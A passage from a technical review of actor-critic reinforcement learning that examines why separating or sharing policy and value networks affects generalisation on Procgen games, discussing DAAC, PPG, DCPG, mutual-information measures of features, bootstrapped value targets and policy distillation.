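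Raileanu and Fergus offer two possible reasons why advantage prediction helped their agents, though they acknowledge that they lack a firm theory. Predicting advantages might act as a regulariser, discouraging memorisation, because advantages depend less on how much of the episode is left. Alternatively, advantages might correspond more closely to the underlying state of the game than to its visual appearance. They did not test these explanations against each other.

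### Why agents with worse value predictions generalised better

A more accurate critic normally helps training because it makes the advantage estimates less noisy. Raileanu and Fergus predicted that when the actor and critic share a trunk, a more accurate critic could also be a sign of overfitting. They trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. At the end of training, they compared the value loss, which is the squared error of the critic's predictions, with the score on unseen levels.

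In most games, agents with a higher value loss scored better on unseen levels. Raileanu and Fergus took this as support for their view that a shared trunk comes to predict value accurately by learning accidental features of the training levels.

The number of training levels could produce this correlation even if sharing a network does no harm. A critic can memorise 200 levels more easily than 10,000, so its error rises as levels are added. A policy trained on more levels also does better on new ones, whatever the critic does. Both effects would still occur in agents with completely separate networks, so those agents would probably show the same correlation. The correlation is expected if sharing does harm, but it does not distinguish that explanation from the simpler one.

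A better test would keep the number of levels fixed. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) came closer to this in *DRED* by training shared-trunk PPO agents on 200 levels and varying how often the agents practised on each one. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the features in the last shared layer. When agents practised on all levels equally, the classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. When agents practised more on levels where the critic's errors were large, the classifier's accuracy fell to 35%, and the gap between training and test scores narrowed.

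Garcin and colleagues explain the connection by splitting the value of a situation into its average over all levels where the situation could occur and the current level's deviation from that average. A critic can predict the deviation only by identifying the level, as with the two Ninja openings. A very low value loss on the training levels is therefore a sign that the features identify them. Practising less on those levels gives the network less chance to memorise them.

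Across all games and practice schedules, the amount of level-specific information in the features correlated at 0.6 with the gap between training and test scores. This supports a link between memorising levels and overfitting that does not depend on the number of levels. However, the schedule that directly favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19%, produced the smallest gap but the worst final test scores, because the agents learned less overall. Changing the schedule also changes what the policy practises, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the critic's accuracy. The number of levels probably explains much of the original correlation, and no experiment here measures how much remains when that number is held constant.

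### Predicted value during an episode

Raileanu and Fergus also tracked the critic's output as an agent played through a Ninja level. As the agent approaches the goal, the true value rises almost linearly, by about 0.01 per step.

The predictions of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels followed this line closely, but those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Since the screen does not show how far away the goal is, Raileanu and Fergus concluded that the first agent had memorised features that indicated how many steps were left.

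DAAC was also trained on 200 levels. The values predicted by its separate value network rose almost linearly with the step number, while the advantages predicted by its policy network had no clear relation to it. Predicting value required knowledge of the level's length, and in DAAC that task trained only the value network. Raileanu and Fergus found similar curves in CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

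Each plot covers a single level, so the curves illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is. We would also expect a flat advantage from the definition, because advantages leave out offsets common to all actions. A near-linear rise does not reliably indicate poor generalisation, because PPG's value predictions rose in the same way even though its overall test score was much better than PPO's.

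The curves also provide little evidence of how DAAC's critic performs on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus describe DAAC as combining accurate values with good generalisation, but they scored the policy on unseen levels and did not report how accurate the critic's predictions were there. If the critic relies on background colours to recognise training levels, separating the networks keeps those colours from influencing the policy through shared features, but does not help the critic judge an unfamiliar level. Decoupling could therefore widen the difference between how the policy and critic generalise.

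In a further experiment, decoupling made the agents' features less sensitive to the background. Raileanu and Fergus collected 1,000 observations from each of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, made 10 versions of every observation with different backgrounds, and measured how much the agents' outputs changed. The features of the DAAC and IDAAC policy networks changed less than those of PPO and PPG trained on the same number of levels, and their advantage predictions generally changed less than the other agents' value predictions. There was no significant difference between methods in how much the action probabilities changed. Raileanu and Fergus consider this comparison inconclusive because several of Procgen's 15 actions can have the same effect, so two policies can behave alike even if they assign different probabilities to those actions.

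### Separating only the last layers

Training two full networks takes more time and memory than training one. Nafi, Glasscock and Hsu tested a compromise in *Attention-based Partial Decoupling of Policy and Value for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The standard Procgen network has 15 convolutional layers. Early layers tend to detect simple patterns in an image, such as edges, and later ones larger shapes and objects. Nafi and colleagues reasoned that the actor and the critic could use the same simple patterns and might need different features only later on, so they shared the first 10 layers and gave the policy and the value function five separate layers each.

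The basic version, PDAC, has no advantage head, no adversarial loss and no separate training phases. Over 10 runs per game, its mean test score was higher than IDAAC's in seven games, equal in three and lower in six. A second version, APDAC, adds attention modules that let each branch give more weight to the features most useful to it. The modules brought only marginal gains, which Nafi and colleagues list as a limitation. APDAC took 3 to 5 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 12 hours for IDAAC.

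These comparisons call for some caution because Nafi and colleagues changed the mini-batch settings to save computation, and their IDAAC agents scored lower in several games than those of Raileanu and Fergus. Even so, PDAC's results are hard to reconcile with the view that any value training of the policy's features causes overfitting, because the value error still trains 10 of the policy's 15 layers.

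If separating five layers helps, separating ten might help more. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu) compared four designs on all 16 games, with five runs each.

| Design | Convolutional layers shared | Total convolutional layers | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
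| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Late separation had the highest interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) on unseen levels, though full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Early separation did worse than late separation, even though it gave the policy more layers of its own. Late separation also did best in Crafter, a survival game with many possible achievements.

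Nafi and colleagues suggest that early separation leaves too much of the policy network without the training signal from the value error. Raileanu and Fergus had tried to solve the same problem with the advantage head. But when Nafi and colleagues added an advantage head to the early-separation design, it helped in only some of the four games they tried. Training the policy and the value function in separate phases helped in most but not all of them.

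The one clear exception to the success of late separation was Plunder, a game in which the player fires at enemy ships while a bar on the screen shows how much time is left. In the earlier experiments, IDAAC scored 17.5 on unseen levels, PDAC 5.8 and PPO 5.4. Nafi and colleagues again found that only full separation succeeded. They used heat maps to estimate which parts of the screen most affected each output. The policy's map covered the whole time bar with late separation, but only the end of the bar and the enemy ships with full separation. They proposed that the bar is so useful for predicting value that it dominates the shared layers and draws the policy's features away from the ships.

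Unlike a background colour, the time bar predicts value just as well on new levels. If Nafi and colleagues are right, a shared trunk can harm the policy even when the critic has learned something that generalises, because learning value takes up too much of the network. But the evidence is limited to a few heat maps, and their fully separate agent also had an advantage head and its own training phases, so its success in Plunder may not come from the separation alone.

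## What the actor's and the critic's features encode

Test scores and heat maps give only indirect evidence of what a network has learned to detect. To measure this more directly, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, with the actor and critic either sharing a network or using separate ones. They then estimated how much information the features contained about the current level, the value, the agent's actions and the order of events.

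### Measuring information in features

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures uncertainty. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $I(X;Y)$ is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats, and the identity of one level out of 200 equally likely ones is worth about 5.3.

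At the end of training, the researchers ran each agent on its training levels for 65,536 steps and sampled 4,096 of those steps. Their estimator finds each sampled step's nearest neighbours in feature space. If the neighbours usually come from the same level as the step, the features contain information about which level the agent is in. Because the samples come from training levels, the estimates do not measure what the features would contain on new levels.

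The table lists the four measures. $Z$ stands for the features at one step and $Z'$ for the features at the next. The last two columns give how each measure changes when PPO's actor and critic have separate networks instead of a shared trunk.

| Measure | What a high value means | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level information, $I(Z;L)$ | The features identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
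| Value information, $I(Z;V)$ | The features predict the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| Action information, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | The features before and after a step reveal which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
| Succession information, $I(Z;Z')$ | The features distinguish consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became better at identifying the level and predicting value, as the Ninja example suggests. The actor's features became worse at identifying the level and better at identifying the action. The largest change was in how much information the features at one step carried about the features at the next. The actor's features carried almost none, while the critic's features at consecutive steps were closely related.

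It may seem odd that the actor's features gained value information while losing level information. Garcin and colleagues split value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{level-invariant}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{level-specific}}.$$

Adding value information raises $I(Z;L)$ if the information is level-specific, such as a background colour that happens to correlate with long levels, but not necessarily if it is level-invariant, such as the distance to a visible goal.

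The study also covered PPG and DCPG. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) introduced DCPG, a variant of PPG that uses delayed value targets. In all three algorithms, the separate critic's features contained more level information than the actor's, but the drop in the actor's level information occurred only in PPO. The next table shows the percentage of the observations' level information that each set of features retained.

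| Algorithm | Shared features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2 | 52.3 | 88.4 |
| PPG | 70.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| DCPG | 77.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |

The actors' features in PPG and DCPG identify the training level better than shared PPO's features do, probably because both algorithms use value distillation. Both still outperform shared PPO, so when the algorithms differ, having less information about the training level in the features is not a reliable sign of a better agent.

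### An inspector on an assembly line

A hypothetical task shows why the two networks might specialise in this way. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting. It accepts or rejects that part, earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and moves on to the next. The episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part, and otherwise ends when no parts are left.

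Garcin and colleagues define a network's optimal features as those that take the fewest different values while still letting it do its task as well as possible. The actor needs only two feature values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If defects occur at random, the current value doesn't help predict the next one, so succession information is zero. The feature determines the action, so action information is as high as it can be.

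An optimal agent gets every decision right, so the value of its situation depends only on how many parts remain. The critic's optimal features, unlike the actor's, therefore amount to a count of the remaining parts. The count falls by one at each step, so consecutive features are closely related, but it does not show whether the agent accepted or rejected a part. The measured changes in PPO's action and succession information were in the directions this example predicts.

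A policy that received only the critic's features could not inspect parts properly. Suppose five parts remain, half of all parts are defective, and a correct decision earns 1 while a mistake earns 0. An agent that can see the parts earns 5. An agent that sees only how many remain can do no better than reject everything, which earns 2.5 on average. The paper describes constant rejection as the best response because it avoids ending the episode, but this depends on the defect rate. If only one part in five is defective, rejecting everything earns 1 on average and accepting everything earns about 2.7, which is still well short of 5.

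In the assembly line task, as with the lock that displays its code, predicting how well a perfect agent will do does not require knowing the right action. The task also shows the opposite failure, because a critic that received only "accept" or "reject" could not count the remaining parts.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared trunk generally cannot provide optimal features for both networks. This follows partly from their definition of optimal, which requires the features to take as few values as possible. A shared trunk with enough capacity could encode both the count and the decision, and each output layer could ignore what it did not need. In the example, a shared trunk has to encode more than either network needs, which becomes a problem if its capacity is limited.

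Making the shared network larger did not remove the difference. Separate actor and critic networks have about twice as many parameters as one shared network, so the researchers compared both designs at several sizes between 0.6 and 4.8 million parameters. A decoupled model outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

Feature learning often aims for a Markov representation, in which the current features and action are enough to predict the next features. The paper proves that features have this property if they retain all the action information and all the succession information in the full state. Separation increased the action information in the actor's features and reduced their succession information, and it did the opposite to the critic's. The sum of the two measures had no significant correlation with performance, so neither network seems to benefit from meeting both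 conditions.

### Level information and the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on the full distribution of levels. If $|L|$ is the number of training levels and the value always lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$, then

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ stands for the actor's features. Garcin and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem by Bertrán and colleagues, which uses the information that the policy contains about the levels. The policy computes its action probabilities from the features, so it cannot contain more level information than they do.

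In a game with a single reward of 10, $D$ is 20. With 200 training levels and 0.5 nats of level information, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20^2}{200} \times 0.5} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points.}$$

With 10,000 levels, the same 0.5 nats would give a bound of 0.2 points.

The Procgen agents had well over 0.5 nats of level information. The observations contained an estimated 3.5 nats, so the percentages in the second table correspond to about 2.3 nats for shared PPO and 1.8 for the separate actor. In a game with a reward of 10, separation would lower the bound from about 3.0 points to 2.7. These numbers are only illustrations, because the estimator can miss some of the information in high-dimensional data.

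An upper bound limits the gap but does not show its actual size. The features may identify the level perfectly well, but there may be no gap if the policy makes no harmful use of that information. Of two agents, the one with the lower bound may have the larger gap. A small gap also doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails equally on every level has a gap of zero. The bound determines the gap's upper limit exactly only when level information is zero, because the agent then cannot do better on its training levels than on the full distribution.

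Even a perfect inspector on the assembly line would encode some information about which level it is in. Suppose 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another. The "reject" feature is then active five times as often in the second level. If the two levels are equally likely, the feature carries about 0.1 nats of information about the level.

### Why separate networks worked this time

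In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, giving the actor and critic separate networks improved PPO's scores on both training and test levels, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had found that PPO with two separate networks trained badly on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. They cite the PPG paper as evidence that decoupling helps, but its results support that claim for PPG and not for the plain two-network version it also tested.

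The number of training passes may explain the difference. In the 2025 experiments, the shared PPO agent made three passes over each batch for both the policy and the value function. The decoupled agent had no advantage head or value distillation, but it made one pass for the actor and nine for the critic, the same numbers that Raileanu and Fergus used for DAAC. The comparison therefore changed the number of passes as well as the architecture. The same is true of the percentages in the first table and the test with larger networks.

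Training in both papers ran for about 1,500 cycles, with eight mini-batches in each pass. The critic gets about 110,000 updates with nine passes per cycle and about 37,000 with three. Cobbe and colleagues used three passes for their PPO baseline and list no different number for their two-network version.

An undertrained critic is a plausible cause of the earlier failure, and Cobbe and colleagues attributed the benefit of PPO's extra passes to the critic. But they also thought that in Procgen the features the policy gained from value prediction mattered more than the critic's accuracy. The two studies also differ in other ways, including training length (100 million steps against 25 million) and batch size (four times larger in the earlier study). Training two separate PPO networks with three passes each, and then with one and nine, would show how much the passes matter.

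The advantage head is another point of disagreement. The researchers added one to decoupled PPO with a weight of 0.25, as in DAAC, which made the agent very similar to DAAC. Comparing this agent with decoupled PPO therefore comes close to the missing ablation, DAAC without its advantage head. The head made no noticeable difference to performance and did not make the actor's features less specific to the training levels. The features retained 53.2% of the available level information with the head and 52.3% without it. In PPG, however, adding the head lowered the figure from 75.5% to 63.3%.

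This suggests a different reading of Raileanu and Fergus's ablation, in which DAAC did better than DVAC, the variant with a value head on the policy network. If the advantage head contributes little, DVAC probably did worse because its value head was harmful. However, the two studies trained their critics on different targets. Raileanu and Fergus used the discounted rewards that followed each step, while the later study used targets that also contain the critic's own estimates. Implementation details can matter too, since the later study's version of PPG scored about 10% higher on test levels than the original, and its version of DCPG about 10% lower.

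### When value distillation helps

PPG's strong test scores had seemed to conflict with the evidence that value training harms the policy's features. The same conflict appeared in the 2025 experiments. PPO improved when its policy network had no value training, but PPG and DCPG also did well with four times as many value distillation updates as shared PPO.

Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data used for distillation. With their settings, shared PPO trains its features to predict value on one batch of 16,384 steps at a time, while PPG's auxiliary phase covers 32 such batches, or about 524,000 steps. A pattern that helps predict value in the few situations of a small batch may fail in a large one, so the larger batch should favour features that work across many levels.

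To test this, they repeated an experiment by Wang and colleagues that varies the size of the distillation batch while keeping the number of updates the same. The batches ranged from one to 32 times the size of a PPO batch. The actor's value information and the agent's performance rose only when distillation used large, varied batches. The actor's level information rose mainly because of the additional updates, whatever the batch size.

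The researchers infer that large batches teach the actor level-invariant information about value. They did not measure this information separately, but the inference fits the result that larger batches increased value information without a matching increase in level information. It also explains why value training could look harmful in some experiments and helpful in others. Value distillation on small batches mostly adds information specific to the training levels, while distillation on large batches also adds information useful on new ones.

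Other side tasks gave similar results. Dynamics prediction trains the features to predict how the game will change. It improved PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO. With it, the share of level information that the actor retained rose from 52.3% to 61.3% in PPO but fell from 76.4% to 69.9% in DCPG. MICo, a method that makes the distances between features reflect differences in value, raised PPO's share to 84.7% and generally reduced performance.

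Garcin and colleagues propose from this that whether a side task encourages level-invariant features matters more than what it predicts. Data augmentation, which trains the agent on altered copies of the images, improved training and test scores in all three algorithms but barely changed any of the four quantities. In PPO, for example, the actor's share of level information was 54.3% with augmentation and 52.3% without. Much of augmentation's benefit must therefore come from something the four quantities do not capture.

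### How a separate critic still affects the actor

In decoupled PPO, the value error never changes the actor's weights, and the critic affects the actor only through the advantage estimate. Even so, the actor's features contained 37% more value information than the features of a shared trunk. Changing how the critic learned its features also tended to change the actor's features in the same direction, though by less.

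This connection could pass on value information in two ways. The advantage estimates could teach the actor's network to extract the same information as the critic's, which the paper calls implicit knowledge transfer. Or they could change the agent's behaviour so that it collects experience in which value is easier to predict. For example, if an agent sometimes wanders and sometimes heads straight for the goal, the same screen can precede very different returns. If it always takes the direct route, the screen predicts the return much better. The actor's features could then contain more value information simply because the images contain more.

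To separate these explanations, Garcin and colleagues also measured the information in the observations, $O$, before any network processed them. They then calculated what share of it the features retained:

$$C(Z;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\, 1\right).$$

Knowledge transfer should raise this share, because the network would become better at extracting value information. A change in the collected experience should raise $I(O;V)$ and leave the share about the same.

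The observations contained more value information after decoupling. The actor's features captured 89.3% of it with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate networks. Because this share hardly changed, the 37% gain in the features implies that the information in the observations rose by about a third. Training the critic with MICo also increased the value information in the observations in most cases, while the actor's share rose only to 93.9%, which was not significant. The paper concludes that the critic biases which experience the agent collects, and that the results appear to rule out knowledge transfer in PPO. The test cannot show whether transfer occurs in PPG or DCPG, because they deliberately distil value into the actor.

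The evidence for a bias in data collection is stronger than the evidence against knowledge transfer. The shares were already close to 90%, so they had little room to rise even if transfer did occur. When the critic trained with MICo, however, the share of level information in the actor's features rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, a statistically significant change. More informative observations cannot explain this increase, because the amount of level information in the observations did not vary significantly, since the policy does not choose which level it plays. Some form of transfer through the advantage estimates therefore remains possible.

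The bias usually made performance worse. MICo improved the critic's value predictions but reduced PPO's scores on Procgen when applied to the critic alone. Adding an advantage head to the actor made no noticeable difference by itself, but sharply improved performance when the critic also used MICo. The head also reduced the value information in the observations, so it may have counteracted the critic's influence on data collection.

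### Later work and off-policy agents

The idea that actors and critics need different features has since spread. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites these findings and describes two risks of sharing a network between them. The features may suit value prediction but not policy improvement if the value error dominates training, and the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training if the policy objective dominates. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) applies DAAC outside games, to an agent that selects the algorithms used to train other models and has to generalise to new tasks.

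PPO, PPG and DCPG are all on-policy algorithms, which train the policy on experience from its recent versions. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from a large store of older experience. Garcin and colleagues suggest them for future work, and there are reasons to expect different results. An off-policy agent's critic usually estimates $Q$, and an accurate estimate is enough to choose the best action. On the assembly line, a critic that predicts $Q$ has to distinguish a good part from a defective one, so its features would also let the actor inspect parts correctly. Stored experience might also weaken the critic's influence on the training data, because much of that data comes from older policies.

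*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) compared six kinds of critic in Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, while keeping the policy objective fixed. Critics that learned advantages instead of action values did not improve performance. The clearest gains came from training the critic on stored multi-step sequences, with targets that combine rewards over different numbers of steps. The advantage result agrees with the finding that advantage prediction made little difference in PPO, but this experiment changed what the critic predicts, whereas DAAC adds advantage prediction to the actor. Performance comparisons like this also do not show whether the features of off-policy actors and critics specialise as they do in PPO.

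## How value targets affect what each network learns

A critic learns by reducing the difference between its estimate for a state and a target value. In PPO, the target depends partly on the critic's own estimates for later states, and it changes as the policy improves. It can also differ between two levels that look the same to the critic. These properties of the target affect what the critic learns, and they also affect the actor through a shared trunk or the advantage estimates.

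### Why bootstrapping favours abrupt differences

The most direct target for a state is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, called a Monte Carlo target. Temporal difference (TD) learning replaces most of that reward with a prediction. Its simplest target is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the next reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. Using the network's estimates for later states in its target is called bootstrapping.

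*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) argued that bootstrapping makes value networks generalise less from one state to another. Early in training, the network's estimates of later rewards contain almost no information, so the targets mostly reflect immediate rewards (Lyle, 2022, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*). Information about a reward 20 steps away has to pass back through many rounds of estimates.

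To analyse this, Lyle and colleagues broke a value function down into patterns across states. A pattern is smooth if its value in each state is close to its average value in the states that come next. More precisely, the patterns are eigenvectors of the matrix of probabilities that the policy moves the agent from one state to another. Averaging a pattern over the next states multiplies it by its eigenvalue $\mu$, which is 1 for a pattern that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that changes sign at every step. If training takes many small steps, the error in a pattern after training time $t$ is

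$$\text{error}(t) = e^{-(1-\gamma\mu)t}\,\text{error}(0) \ \text{ with TD targets}, \qquad \text{error}(t) = e^{-t}\,\text{error}(0) \ \text{ with Monte Carlo targets}.$$

Monte Carlo learning corrects every pattern at the same rate, while TD learning corrects the smooth ones last.

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, earning 1 each time it leaves the first and nothing when it leaves the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values are about 50.25 and 49.75. Their average of 50 is the smooth part, and their difference of 0.5 is the non-smooth part. If both estimates start at zero, by time $t = 2$ they reach 98% of the true difference but only 2% of the true average under TD learning, and 86% of both under Monte Carlo learning.

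TD learning supplies the details of the value function before its broad patterns. In a lookup table, which stores each state's value separately, this order only affects how long learning takes. In a neural network, every update changes the predictions for many states at once. Networks trained on fixed targets tend to fit broad patterns first and details later, and the broad patterns are the most likely to hold in unseen states. Lyle and colleagues argue that when a network fits abrupt differences early on, it develops features that limit how much an update for one state affects the others, and that it then generalises poorly even after the targets become smoother. In a small experiment, they trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions and then on a value function. These networks predicted poorly for states between the training states.

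Weak generalisation between states can make bootstrapping more stable. Lyle and colleagues simulated a ring of 50 states and updated the value estimates for only 40 of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and updates that spread widely between states, the TD estimates grew without limit, while the Monte Carlo estimates did not.

The formula above assumes a fixed policy, a lookup table and one-step targets. PPO on Procgen normally uses targets that combine rewards over different numbers of steps, with $\lambda = 0.95$. Repeating the calculation for such targets replaces $1-\gamma\mu$ with

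$$\frac{1-\gamma\mu}{1-\lambda\gamma\mu}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.999, one-step TD learning corrects the least smooth pattern about 2,000 times as fast as the constant one. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the ratio falls to about 50. The imbalance is still large, but it should affect PPO's critic much less than the one-step ratio implies.

### How far one update spreads

Lyle and colleagues introduced a measure called update rank to test the argument on trained networks. They sample a set of recorded steps, make one training update on a single step, and record how the network's output changes on all of them. They repeat this for each step from the same starting weights, which gives a matrix with one row per update. The update rank is the number of independent patterns in that matrix, ignoring any weaker than a tenth of the strongest. In a lookup table, each update changes only its own entry,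 so the rank is as high as possible. In a network with a single weight, every update changes the outputs in the same pattern, so the rank is 1. A lower rank therefore suggests more generalisation and less memorisation.

They first measured update rank in deep Q-networks, which estimate action values and have no separate policy, on Atari video games. In games with frequent rewards, the rank after 5 million frames was well above that of an untrained network. The rank stayed low when agents trained without any reward, as the argument predicts, because their targets contain no abrupt differences to fit.

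The comparison with policies involved shared-trunk PPO agents and DAAC agents trained on only 10 levels of each Procgen game, with four runs each. DAAC's critic had a clearly higher update rank than the other networks in every game, at least early in training and often throughout. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, DAAC's actor had a much lower rank early on than networks whose training included the value error. But the actors' rank sometimes overtook that of DAAC's critic later, so the policy objective does not guarantee a low rank.

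The ranks of actors and critics are also hard to compare because their matrices record different quantities. Each entry in a critic's matrix is a change in value, which can be positive or negative, while each entry in an actor's matrix is the size of the change in the action probabilities, which cannot be negative. A matrix without negative entries tends to have one dominant pattern, which can lower the actor's measured rank even if its updates spread no further than the critic's. Comparing DAAC's critic with PPO's value output avoids this problem, and DAAC's critic still had the higher rank.

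It is also unclear how much DAAC's critic bootstrapped. Lyle and colleagues say it received only TD updates, but Raileanu and Fergus define its target as the discounted rewards that followed each step. If the code follows that definition, something other than bootstrapping must explain the critic's high rank.

### Copying a finished policy into a fresh network

If early value targets do lasting damage, a new network that never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with policy distillation, in which a freshly initialised network (the student) learns to reproduce the action probabilities of a trained agent (the teacher). The teachers were the PPO agents from the previous experiment. The students trained on observations the teachers had collected, without value targets or rewards.

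The students scored significantly better than their teachers on unseen levels of BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. Across the games tested, the gap between training and test scores was the same or smaller after distillation. The benefit varied widely between games.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of TD updates and to the student's fixed targets. The experiment does not separate these two effects. A PPO policy changes throughout training, and a network trained to match a changing policy may generalise worse even without a critic. Distilling DAAC's actor, which is not trained on the value error, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If its students improved as much as PPO's, value updates to the policy's features could not be the main cause.

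Lyle and colleagues trained student networks on Atari games to copy either a teacher deep Q-network's values or the actions it chose. When noise altered the image, both kinds of student changed their actions less often than the teacher did, and those that copied actions changed theirs least. They also matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of four games. A finished value function is therefore easier to learn from than the changing targets that produced it, but copying actions worked even better.

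In a separate comparison, students that learned advantages scored well and had a much lower update rank than students that learned action values. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the advantage function may be much smoother. This fits with DAAC's use of advantages as the policy's side task, although the benefit of that task is disputed.

### Making the critic wait

Moon, Lee and Song also wanted to stop the critic memorising its training data, but they did so by changing when it trains. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, they measured memorisation by stiffness. If $g(s)$ is the gradient of the value error in state $s$, the stiffness between two states is

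$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}.$$

Stiffness lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, a small training step that reduces the error in one state also reduces the error in the other. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the other state's error, and if it is negative, the step increases that error.

Moon, Lee and Song trained PPG agents on 1 to 200 levels for 8 million steps and averaged the stiffness over all pairs of states in samples of 16,384. In most games, stiffness fell as the number of levels rose. They argue that the critic relies more on memorisation when it has less experience of each level, which drops from 8 million steps with one level to 40,000 with 200.

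This may only appear to contradict Raileanu and Fergus's evidence that critics memorise levels less when there are more of them, because they compared value estimates for opening scenes, while stiffness measures whether learning about one state helps with another. Stiffness could also fall simply because more pairs of states come from different levels. With one training level, every pair comes from the same level, but with 200 equally common levels, about 99.5% of pairs come from different ones. The gradients for the two states in such a pair may have less in common even if the critic has memorised nothing. Comparing algorithms on the same number of levels avoids this problem.

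The first two methods tested restrained PPG's critic directly. One lowered the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and the other penalised large value estimates. Each raised PPG's average training and test scores by about 10% of PPO's score, but the value estimates stopped rising too early and were still too low at the end of training.

Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG) avoids this permanent bias. Like PPG, it alternates between two phases, but it uses a single network for the policy and the value function. In the policy phase, the policy trains on 32 successive batches while a penalty keeps the value estimates close to their earlier values. In the auxiliary phase, the value function trains on all 32 batches together while a penalty keeps the policy stable. A training run of 25 million steps contains only 47 complete rounds, so the value function updates rarely but on varied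 data. Its estimates are too low early in training because they lag behind an improving policy, but in most games they catch up later.

DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG at every number of levels in 12 of the 16 games. The next table gives average scores over 10 runs with 200 training levels, scaled so that PPO is 100.

| Algorithm | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| DAAC | 104.4 ± 4.1 | 136.7 ± 7.6 |
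| PPG | 136.7 ± 4.4 | 160.3 ± 6.3 |
| DCPG with an extra, undelayed critic | 147.5 ± 1.9 | 174.4 ± 4.9 |
| DCPG | 148.9 ± 4.3 | 184.5 ± 5.2 |

A further version, DDCPG, also learns to recognise which changes an action can cause, and it scored 202.2 on test levels.

About 22 points of DCPG's 24-point average lead over PPG come from two games, BigFish, where it scored 23.1 against PPG's 16.4, and Dodgeball, where it scored 6.7 against 3.6. PPO scores very low in both, so these differences weigh heavily in the average. DCPG had the higher mean in nine games and PPG in six, including CoinRun and Ninja, two of the games where Raileanu and Fergus had illustrated critics memorising the length of a level.

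In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, DAAC outscored PPG on test levels. Moon, Lee and Song found that reproducing DAAC's published results required different settings for some games. With the same settings for every game, DAAC fell well behind PPG. In Plunder, for example, DAAC scored 5.6 and PPG scored 13.7. Part of DAAC's earlier lead may therefore have come from tuning.

### Why a lagging critic can still train a good policy

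The version with an extra critic shows that the delay helps in two ways. The extra critic trains as often as PPG's value network and computes the advantages, so the delayed value function only trains the policy's features. This version scored 14 points more than PPG, which suggests that the delayed value function gives the policy better features. The full algorithm also uses the delayed estimates to compute advantages, and it scored 10 points more than this version.

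The timing of value distillation cannot explain the first improvement, because PPG's policy network also learns about value only in the auxiliary phase. PPG's value targets come from a critic that trains continually, while DCPG's come from the delayed value function itself. DCPG also holds its value estimates steady while the policy changes. The experiment does not show which difference matters more.

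The second improvement may seem surprising, since the delayed critic is less accurate early in training. But an advantage estimate subtracts one value estimate from another, so an error common to successive states mostly cancels. If every estimate is too low by an amount $c$, each $\delta_t$ before the end of an episode changes by only $(1-\gamma)c$. Added up with PPO's usual weights, the advantage far from the end of the episode changes by

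$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,c \approx 0.02\,c$$

for $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. A critic that is too low by 2 everywhere shifts such an advantage by about 0.04. This explains why a uniform lag does little harm, but not why it should help.

Garcin and colleagues found a large amount of level information in DCPG's features, so less memorisation of levels is not an obvious explanation either.

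### One value for several environments

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) identifies a different problem with value targets. When an actor trains in several environments and the critic cannot distinguish between them, the critic minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of the environments' values, weighted by how often each environment occurs. This average may differ from the correct value in every environment.

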